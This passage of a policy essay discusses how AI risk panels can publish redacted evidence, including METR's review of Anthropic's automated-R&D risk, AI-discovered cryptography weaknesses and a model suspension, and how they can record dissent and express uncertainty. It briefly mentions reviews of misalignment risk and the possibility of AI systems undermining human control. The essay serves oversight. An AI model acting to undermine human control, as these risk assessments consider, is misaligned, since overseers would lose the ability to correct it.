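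The assessment also showed why outsiders should want someone to read the private version. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report could not learn this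 until 5 November.

Anthropic's case for the redactions has some merit. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. In METR's case, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. If a faster race makes AI more dangerous, publishing such information is dangerous too. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose each one mainly serves.

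A committee of British MPs asked for the full report anyway. White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the company could provide neither the unredacted report nor the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day under the same title. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but pointed out that the company could still show them to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

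Byrne's distinction seems right. White's letter explains why competitors should not see the material, but a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. A committee could still leak the material, or MPs could misread technical evidence that METR itself found ambiguous. Anthropic could address both risks by letting one or two of the committee's expert advisers read the report in a secure room. It could also ask the UK's AI Security Institute, which it already works with, to read the report on the committee's behalf. But the institute is part of the government, so Parliament would be relying on the executive for its evidence, as OTA's founders were trying to avoid doing.

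### Two disclosures about cryptography

Anthropic handled other findings much more openly that month. On 16 November, it showed several cryptographers new results, including a quantum attack on some kinds of lattice. Lattice cryptography protects messages with mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and it is a leading way to replace the codes that future quantum computers could break.

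Those cryptographers belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 named members serve in a personal capacity and mostly work at universities. Otto (2026) reported on 29 November, in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, that the group launched while people were speculating online that AI had broken encryption. There was no public evidence of a practical break.

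The next day, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that, against the current US standards, the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of practical reach. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short. The attack matters because it means these systems' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed if engineers enlarged them in a certain way. The group expected the attack to improve, but still recommended moving to the new standards. It also wanted standards bodies to approve alternatives based on different mathematics.

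This is close to how publication should work. Experts had two weeks to study the results in private, and their explanation was available before most readers had time to panic. Anthropic decided which cryptographers saw the work early, but that matters less when anyone who disagrees with them can check the mathematics.

CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Companies and panels tend to overlook this evidence. A long, serious attempt that failed gives defenders a reason for confidence, and publishing it usually helps attackers much less than publishing a successful method would. An AI panel could likewise publish which dangerous tasks a model had failed to complete and how hard the testers had tried to make it succeed.

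The other findings stayed secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said there was "no immediate threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.

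Keeping the methods secret was clearly right, because an attacker could use them and replacing cryptography takes a long time. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the weaknesses, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. The public conclusion was also enough for most organisations to act on, since the advice is to adopt standards that already exist.

But the companies could probably have disclosed more without helping attackers. Their statement names no algorithm. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people on social media to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of codes behind most secure web traffic. Organisations should not have to rely on a social media post to decide which systems to replace first. The statement also names no outside cryptographer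 who has checked the findings, and it gives no reason for hiding the dates. Exact dates might reveal which generation of model is capable of such work. But without at least approximate dates, outsiders cannot tell how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses or how long the government waited before warning anyone.

Officials could also have explained more clearly why something that posed no immediate threat needed action right away. Most of the explanation is in the NSA's announcement. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit yet may still expose secrets sent now.

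### The order that suspended Fable and Mythos

Organisations are free to ignore a warning about cryptography, but the export-control directive of June 2026 cut off users worldwide from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The grounds for such an order should be made more public than the grounds for a warning, because the people affected need to know whether to challenge the order, wait for it to end or look for another supplier.

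The order raises the technical question of whether the models were dangerous enough to justify it, and the institutional question of whether anyone competent had told the Commerce Department that they were. If Transformer is right that CAISI's evaluations made little difference to the decision, officials should not present them as the basis for the order.

A government that issues such an order could publish the testers' conclusion the same day. It would describe in general terms which dangerous tasks the model had completed, under what conditions, and whether the testers had finished. It need not publish the prompts that produced an attack or the names of vulnerable systems. The department could then add its own reasons, such as intelligence about who was trying to obtain the model, and mark them as its own.

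When the government lifts the order, it should also explain why. The developer may have fixed the problem, new tests may have shown that the danger was smaller than it looked, or ministers may have decided to accept the risk. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, and a foreign government deciding whether to let its hospitals use the model again would want to know.

### Publishing part of the evidence

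Advisers have four main ways to publish only part of their advice, and they can combine them. Each would have helped in at least one of these cases.

**A panel can publish a summary and keep sensitive details in a secret annex.** OTA did this with its missile defence study, and it suits the cryptography findings well. The summary can list what organisations need to replace, while the annex explains to a few trusted people how the attack works. But secrecy can also prevent scrutiny. MPs who wanted to scrutinise METR's assessment could read the public report but not the private evidence. Before the work begins, a panel should settle who may read the annex, and at least one reader should answer to neither the company nor the minister. For an order like the one in June, that reader could be a committee of Congress.

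**Delayed release** works when a secret loses its value while the public is still interested in it. Details of how a developer trained its models in October 2026 may be of little use to competitors a year or two later, so Anthropic could promise to release much of METR's evidence on a fixed date. Delay protects less in cryptography, because publishing the methods after everyone has changed their systems would still help anyone who had stored old messages. Delayed release would have been almost useless during the June suspension, when people needed to know the reasons within days, though it could help Congress judge the decision afterwards. In every case, someone should set the date in advance and have to justify moving it, because otherwise the material might never be released.

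**A cleared reviewer can certify that the summary is fair.** METR has come closest to doing this, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers could therefore take the public version more or less at face value. In November, METR had told readers that they could not do so. Certification is useful because the reviewer can give a negative verdict like this one.

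What a reviewer can publish depends on its contract. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during its checks. But a company with a veto could block a damning review, so readers can't tell whether they are seeing all the reviews or only the favorable ones. In the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. A government panel should insist on at least these disclosure rights.

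The researcher Ajeya Cotra raises a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that the science of losing control of AI is too young for this kind of checking. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". Accountants can certify a company's books because they broadly agree on what honest books look like, and a competent reviewer in cryptography can check whether an attack works. By contrast, METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain what to make of it.

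Cotra's objection is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, but the certificate is still useful. METR read the private August report and told the public something important that it would not otherwise have learned. Where the science is unsettled, a panel should use at least two reviewers who started with different views about the risk, and let each write a separate certificate. If they read the same secret evidence and disagree about whether the summary is fair, the public should know about the disagreement.

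**Advisers should publish a list of what is missing from their reports, and why.** This takes little effort, and there is rarely a good excuse for not doing it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered, but a vague entry is still better than none. Anthropic and OpenAI gave a very short version of such a list for their cryptography findings when they said they were withholding methods and exact timelines.

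The list of redactions would be more useful if each entry stated who asked for the redaction and whether it was meant to keep information from attackers or from competitors. Advisers should keep a method for breaking internet encryption secret even if many people would like to see it. Protecting a developer's commercial advantage is a weaker reason for secrecy, and advisers should sometimes publish the evidence anyway when it bears on whether the public is in danger.

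At present, whoever wants information kept secret usually decides whether it is. Ministers would decide under the Cabinet Office's reply, and Anthropic decided in the case of METR's evidence. A panel could instead send disputed entries to a retired judge with a security clearance, who would hear both sides and rule within a few days. A company would probably accept this more readily from a panel it was already legally required to deal with than from one it had let in voluntarily.

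## Consensus and recorded disagreement

Even if a panel publishes everything it writes, it can hide disagreements by not recording them. SAGE's minutes often omitted disagreements, and two people close to its work gave the Covid-19 Inquiry opposite views on whether this mattered.

Jonathan Van-Tam objected to giving a prime minister several opinions because the decision would then rest on one person's view rather than one that many specialists had discussed and tested. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist in the modelling group, thought SAGE put "too much emphasis on consensus and too little on minority views". He believed a single answer gives ministers too few options and steers them towards a particular policy.

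Both worries are reasonable. A minister who can't judge between two epidemiologists will probably pick whoever is more confident or has the more convenient answer. But if ministers never hear about the dispute, whoever drafts the minutes has in effect settled it for them.

### Where SAGE's consensus came from

Deirdre Hine reviewed Britain's response to swine flu and recommended in July 2010 that ministers receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". According to Hallett, officials devised SAGE's consensus minutes in response.

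Chris Whitty wanted SAGE to give "a central view of scientific understanding at that point in time" and, where necessary, the spread of opinion around it, rather than claim a consensus that scientists had not reached. Angela McLean similarly told the Inquiry that a consensus is not a compromise. If half the modellers think each case infects 0.8 other people and half think 1.2, none of them believes a compromise figure of 1, and reporting it would hide their disagreement over whether the epidemic is shrinking or growing.

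In practice the minutes mostly recorded the central view and left out the range of views around it. Officials who observed the meetings heard the whole debate and could have challenged the minutes, but Hallett was unsure whether they felt able to. Scotland's advisory group also wrote consensus advice, but it said when its members had not reached consensus. That small change would have addressed much of Woolhouse's complaint.

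Hallett thought the delay of at most two days was worthwhile, and that recording every variant of opinion would have taken significantly longer. She recommended keeping consensus minutes but adding the group's level of confidence, its main uncertainties and their causes. The causes may be the most useful of these to a minister. If advisers are unsure because they lack hospital data, the minister can order someone to get it, but more hospital data may not help if they disagree about how people will behave.

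This arrangement seems good for an emergency, but an AI panel with months to write a report has less excuse for leaving out its members' disagreements.

### The groupthink charge

Two House of Commons committees were much harsher than Hallett. In 2021 they jointly called the early decisions on lockdown and social distancing, and the advice behind them, "one of the most important public health failures the UK has ever experienced". They partly blamed groupthink, and criticised the lack of international experts and of meaningful outside challenge, as Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022) recount in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*.

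Recording minority views would not have solved this problem. The modellers were slow to study lockdown because they doubted that ministers would accept it, so there was no finished minority analysis to record. Someone from outside the group, such as a doctor from northern Italy, might have asked why Britain was not modelling what Italy was already doing.

Michie and colleagues give a later example. Before ministers lifted the remaining restrictions in July 2021, modellers predicted what would happen to infections afterwards, but not what would happen if the restrictions stayed, apparently because nobody had asked them to. Even if every member of the group had agreed with every number, the advice would still have lacked the most obvious comparison.

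Experts sometimes agree because the evidence supports one conclusion, though it is easy to call their agreement groupthink after a failure. It is fairer to ask whether they examined the main alternative and can explain why they rejected it.

### What experiments on groups have found

Groups can overlook things that only some of their members know. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full information. When every student read all of it, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. In other groups, each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths. Those groups still had all the facts between them, but only 24% chose the best candidate in one version of the experiment and 12% in another.

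Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Later studies found that groups spend most of their time on facts that all their members already know. Li Lu and colleagues' 2012 review of 65 studies found that groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

An AI panel could easily face a hidden profile. Suppose it has to judge whether a model can break into well-defended networks. A model tester knows that the model succeeded against a test network with one unusual weakness. A network engineer knows that many hospitals have the same weakness, and an intelligence analyst knows that a criminal group is trying to get the model. Each might privately call the risk moderate, but together they have the evidence for calling it high.

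In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps groups make decisions by giving 135 three-person groups a hidden-profile problem with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that were initially divided did significantly better, even when no member favoured the right candidate, and better still when one did. Disagreement made the groups discuss the evidence more intensively and with less bias towards what they already believed.

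This is a strong argument for choosing panel members who disagree, because even a member who turns out to be wrong can improve the answer. But disagreement does not always help. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the groups with the 12% success rate were the ones whose information had been divided to make their members disagree.

A panel might try to get the same benefit by telling one member to argue the other side. In work published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned devil's advocates with people who really held a minority view, and found that the real dissenters prompted more original thinking. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps they felt they had dealt with the objections, or saw no need to persuade someone who was playing a part. An assigned critic is probably still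 better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

Most of these experiments used students who met once, did not know each other and faced a problem whose answer the researchers had fixed in advance. Panel members read papers beforehand, meet for months and know each other's specialities. Knowing the specialities should help, since Stasser found in the 1990s that groups pooled more of their information when they knew who was expert in what. Other differences may hurt. A student has little to lose by contradicting a stranger, but a young researcher may hesitate to contradict a famous professor who reviews grant applications.

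Hospital teams have shown the same problem as students. In 1996 James Larson and colleagues gave members of small hospital teams different parts of a patient's history. The teams talked more about the facts members had in common, and raised them earlier. But nobody seems to have run such an experiment on a panel that has worked together for two years, and an AI panel may not learn the right answer until long after it reports. So the experiments are better evidence for how to choose members and run meetings than for how to write up the result.

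### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

American intelligence agencies put disagreements in writing. In their October 2002 joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, most agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate included the bureau's reasons under the bureau's name.

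The bureau thought the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. An important piece of that evidence was Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which the majority thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The bureau rejected this view, relying on Energy Department experts who thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. The Energy Department agreed with the bureau about the tubes but still sided with the majority on the programme as a whole.

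After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme. But the bureau had not dissented from the estimate's mistaken findings on chemical and biological weapons.

The dissent did not stop the war, and the administration may already have made up its mind. But the way officials presented the estimate also weakened the dissent. They published a short public version that mentioned a difference of opinion about the tubes without naming the agencies on each side, and left out the bureau's broader objection. Few members of Congress reportedly read the full classified text before voting. An AI panel should therefore put any serious dissent in its summary, next to the conclusion it disputes, since many ministers will read only the summary.

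### Two views of AI on the same day

Experts disagree widely about AI. On 10 November 2026, two groups published accounts of where the technology is going that would lead a minister to do quite different things.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario "AI 2027". They all think that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

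Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this, they calculated that AI's own contribution had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

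The two groups could accept the same evidence from METR and still disagree. Kapoor and colleagues can believe that Anthropic is progressing faster but doubt that AI is close to replacing researchers, given its poor results on open-ended work. Lifland and colleagues can reply that most of the acceleration seems to come from AI already helping with real research, however messy that research is. But people still direct that research, and the dispute is largely over how soon AI could do research without them.

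The two sides had tried to find common ground a year earlier, at a workshop in July 2025. Participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised not to find any. The workshop led to a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, whose writers included Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Kapoor and Narayanan. All the writers thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo have since moved a long way from that view. A minister who still relied on the essay in late 2026 would have wrongly thought that the experts agreed on timing.

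The writers' agreement on policy may have lasted better. They supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and thought current AI should not control critical systems. These measures make sense on either forecast. A panel could present such measures as common ground and then say that its members disagree about a pause. That would help a minister more than a statement that experts hold a range of views.

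Splitting a large dispute into smaller ones also helps. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims by the other side, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling AI is enough without aligning it. If a panel voted on each claim, its members might find they disagreed about only two or three.

### How the AI panels record disagreement

Both camps took part in the International AI Safety Report that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. Kapoor and Bommasani were in its writing group, Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Lifland was an informal reviewer. In the foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the chair had acknowledged that experts disagreed, especially about future AI.

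The 2026 edition handles some disagreements well. Its summary explains that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those AI replaces, while others think automation could significantly reduce employment and wages, so a minister can see what the dispute is about. On the pace of AI progress up to 2030, the summary lists slowing down, continuing at the current rate and accelerating dramatically as plausible, with a possible cause for a slowdown and for an acceleration. Almost anyone could accept that sentence, but it doesn't show how many contributors expected each outcome, which a minister with a limited budget for preparation would want to know.

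The introduction acknowledges that the contributors "differ on some points". The disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, or even of the chair, who has ultimate responsibility for it. This lets the writers describe a dispute without getting both sides to approve the description.

The UN panel's 40 members are jointly responsible for their report, so they have to agree even on how to describe their disagreements. Although the panel has a mandate to document disagreement, its members claim a "broad consensus" in the report's disclaimer and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

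Tucker and colleagues complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements. They slightly overstated the disclaimer by quoting it as "no member endorses every point", but the complaint is fair. A reader can't tell from the disclaimer whether one member doubted a minor example or 15 doubted the warning about losing control of AI. The panel did list subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, but members can be equally unsure about a subject without disagreeing.

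Members may also disagree about emphasis. Tucker and colleagues questioned why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the harms of existing systems. A member could share that objection and still accept every sentence in the report. Tucker and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its method for handling minority positions, and to present competing views with the basis for each. The panel had only about a month and a half to write its first report, which partly excuses the omissions, but it could easily make these changes in time for the full report in 2027.

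### Ways to record a disagreement

The most direct way to record disagreement is a signed minority note. It should be short and state which conclusion the signatories reject, why, and what they would tell the minister instead. The majority should print a reply, and the panel should state how many members took each side. Without the numbers, one dissenter on a panel of 40 could look like half of the field, and a company or campaign group could exploit this. If members face threats, the panel can publish the numbers and the reasoning without names.

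To avoid the delays that worried Hallett, a panel could reserve these notes for disagreements that might change the minister's decision. A dispute over whether AI will replace researchers in 2027 or 2040 would qualify, because it affects whether the government should prepare now. The notes also partly answer Van-Tam, because a minister who reads that 34 members hold one view and six hold another, with reasons, has less need to ask which expert to believe.

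The Bank of England's interest-rate committee already discloses its disagreements. It publishes how each member voted, and Michie and colleagues praise it for being frank about members' different interpretations of the evidence. But it votes on one narrow question at a time, and its members make the decision themselves rather than advising someone else. An AI panel would need to define its questions just as precisely for a vote count to be of much use.

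Minority notes won't help if members keep their doubts to themselves. Before a discussion, the chair can ask each member to write down a private estimate and any relevant fact the others may not know. This takes perhaps an hour, so even SAGE could do it in a crisis. In 2010, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned one another's preferences at the start paid less attention to the evidence and made worse decisions. The secretariat should therefore circulate the facts before the estimates.

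If everyone on the panel agrees and the stakes are very high, a second team can check the conclusion. The team should see the same evidence, including any secret test results, and write its answer before reading the panel's. This is expensive, and few people outside AI companies are qualified, so it makes most sense for decisions such as banning a model.

A badly chosen second team can ruin the exercise. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet military strength. Its members were already known for hawkish views, and many of their alarming conclusions later proved exaggerated. Boris Johnson held his own "challenge" meeting on 20 September 2020 with dissenting scientists and Sweden's state epidemiologist. He was right to want a challenge, but a minister who picks the challengers can find support for almost any policy. The panel's chair should choose the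 second team before anyone knows the panel's answer, and include people who lean in different directions.

Finally, a panel can ask each side what evidence would change its mind. The writers of the joint essay made a start on this. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if AI as capable as top humans were developed and deployed within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Both sides said they were working on measurements that could show early on which future was more likely. A panel could set out the dispute of November 2026 like this:

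| | Lifland and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expectation | AI that can replace the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Fast progress in AI, with slower effects on society |
| Important evidence | Faster progress at Anthropic | Poor results on open-ended research |
| What should make them less confident | No further speed-up by late 2027 | AI agents' research papers start to satisfy expert reviewers |
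| Preferred response | A pause, then an international agreement | Resilience and reform of institutions |

Neither group has agreed to the third row, and negotiating it would probably be the hardest part. Each side would want a test that its opponents might soon fail but that it could pass for years. The panel should settle the wording before the results come in, give each test a date, and name someone outside both camps to judge it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve, so the panel could start with those.

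## Telling ministers how uncertain the advice is

Advisers can agree and still be unsure, and SAGE often failed to say how sure it was. Its Covid-19 minutes only occasionally rated findings by confidence. Chris Whitty told Hallett that SAGE should have been more disciplined about this from the start.

Ministers also struggled with the numbers they did get. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers doubted their own ability to understand technical material. Patrick Vallance's private notes describe Boris Johnson as "clearly bamboozled" after a meeting about schools in May 2020. In June Vallance wrote that the prime minister found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand", and in July that he was struggling with doubling times. Vallance did not think Johnson was necessarily unusual in this.

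Both ideas will come up in briefings on AI. If a model doubles a criminal's chance of breaking into a hospital network, that chance might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, or from 20% to 40%. The minister needs the absolute figures to know whether the increase matters. As for doubling times, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's estimates of the length of software task that leading models can finish in about half of attempts. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. A minister who pictures steady growth would expect it to take another two years to reach 24 hours, but it would take about three months if the doubling continued.

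The most damaging confusion in 2020 was between forecasts and scenarios. A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many cases there will be next week, while a scenario estimates what would happen under certain conditions, such as how many people would need intensive care if new restrictions began next month. In the autumn, modellers drafted "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. The government then used them in its public case for the second lockdown. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians unfairly attacked the modellers for bad predictions, even though the scenarios assumed no countermeasures and the lockdown was one.

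The modellers had tried to prevent such misunderstandings. They wrote explanatory papers for ministers, and Angela McLean briefed journalists. From January 2021 she often attended meetings of the Covid-19 Taskforce to answer questions, and she arranged for two modellers to work there part-time. Hallett found that the misunderstandings persisted throughout the pandemic.

Besides asking for minutes that state confidence and the causes of uncertainty, Hallett recommended a short training module on scientific and modelling concepts, which ministers and officials, including press officers, would take at the start of an emergency. For AI, that would probably be too late, because people may not agree on when the emergency started. New ministers could instead take the module when they are appointed. Training won't make a badly written brief clear, so advisers also need to choose the right format.

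### Words, ranges and ratings

Many advisers use a fixed scale of words. The climate panel and the UK's intelligence analysts each have seven terms.

| Climate panel | Meaning | UK intelligence yardstick | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | Over 99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Very likely | Over 90% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
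| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% | Remote chance | 0–5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" to a British intelligence analyst but "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that NATO has its own scale, on which "likely" starts at 60%. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20% (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019, *Verbal probabilities*). An AI panel will probably recruit people from several of these traditions, so it should agree on one scale before it starts drafting.

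A numerical range, such as "between 5% and 20%", avoids this problem but can be read in two ways. It could mean that the advisers jointly think the true figure lies in that range, or that the most optimistic member said 5% and the most pessimistic said 20%. Whoever writes the brief has to state which meaning is intended.

A confidence rating describes the quality of the evidence, which is separate from how likely the event is. Suppose a tester runs a model against 500 realistic copies of hospital networks and it breaks into 50. The tester can say with high confidence that the model's chance of success is about 10%. An adviser who has seen no tests might also estimate 10% from older models, but with low confidence. Another round of tests would probably leave the tester's figure near 10% but could easily move the adviser's guess to 1% or 50%. A minister who gets the guess should consider paying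 for tests before making an expensive decision.

*Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes a US government climate report that states both how likely a claim is and how confident its writers are in that judgement. They had very high confidence that extreme heat was already becoming more frequent and intense. They judged it "virtually certain" that this would continue as the world warmed, but had only high confidence in that judgement. If advisers give a confidence rating alone, a minister may take "low confidence that the model is dangerous" to mean "the model is probably safe", when it may only mean that nobody has tested it properly.

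### How readers interpret the words

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers in Illinois to read 13 sentences from the climate panel's 2007 report, some slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the scientists had in mind, and the lowest and highest probabilities they could have meant. One group saw only the words, another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw numbers beside the words in every sentence.

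Very few people in the first two groups understood the words as the panel intended. Only 3% of those without the table gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, and the table raised this to just 6%. Three-quarters of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 90%, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. People generally thought likely events were less likely than the scientists meant, and unlikely events more likely. Many also put some of the terms in the wrong order.

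*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported a much larger test, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) puts the total at almost 11,000 responses and adds that people in every sample again read the phrases as closer to 50% than intended. When the researchers printed the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", readers came closer to the intended meaning in every language. An international AI panel could do this at almost no cost.

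Redefining the words to fit ordinary usage also helps. Budescu and colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans used the terms, then tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of the readers' estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that scales built this way also outperformed those used by American and British intelligence. But most of the readers' estimates still fell outside the new ranges, so the numbers are needed anyway. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that the research it reviewed unanimously criticised using words alone.

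Unlike these volunteers, ministers can ask their advisers what a word like "likely" means, but they have no reason to ask if they think they already know.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Advisers may leave out their doubts because they fear looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four online experiments that tested this fear with 4,249 people. In one text, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

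Across the four experiments, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The vague sentence also slightly lowered trust in the people who produced the number (by 0.21), but the range had no detectable effect on that. One experiment used immigration figures, and people's views on immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. That is encouraging for a subject as divisive as AI.

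The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% followed by the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people about Covid-19 statistics and found that a range might slightly reduce trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

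This is good evidence that advisers can put a range around a measurement, but weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because these ranges were mostly narrow and described the present. People might react much worse to being told that the chance of a catastrophe is somewhere between 1% and 30%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier studies of environmental risks, in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. Some loss of trust in the number is also appropriate, since people should trust a shaky estimate less than a firm one.

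### Ten experts and a minister who acts at 10%

Suppose the panel has defined "catastrophe", and ten experts estimate the chance that AI will cause one within ten years. Five say 1% and five say 30%. The secretariat wants one number for the summary.

The plain average of 1% and 30% is 15.5%. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 30% means odds of 3 to 7. The natural logarithms of these odds are about −4.60 and −0.85, and their average is −2.72. Converting back gives odds of about 0.066 to 1, or a probability of about 6%.

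A minister has decided to restrict the most capable models if the risk is above 10%.

| Summary | What the minister reads | What the minister does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 15.5% | Restricts the models |
| Average of the log odds | About 6% | Leaves them alone |
| American intelligence terms | "Very unlikely", for either average | Has to guess |
| Both groups' estimates | Five experts say 1%, five say 30% | Asks why they disagree |

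So whoever picks the formula has made the decision, probably without meaning to. The plain average is the right figure for a minister who thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. Averaging log odds has a good record on questions that are settled quickly. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that a method based on it combined geopolitical forecasts better than simple averages did. But averaging log odds is very sensitive to small probabilities. If the five optimists had said 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the plain average would barely change, but the log-odds figure would fall from 6% to below 1%. Few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart when thinking about something that has never happened.

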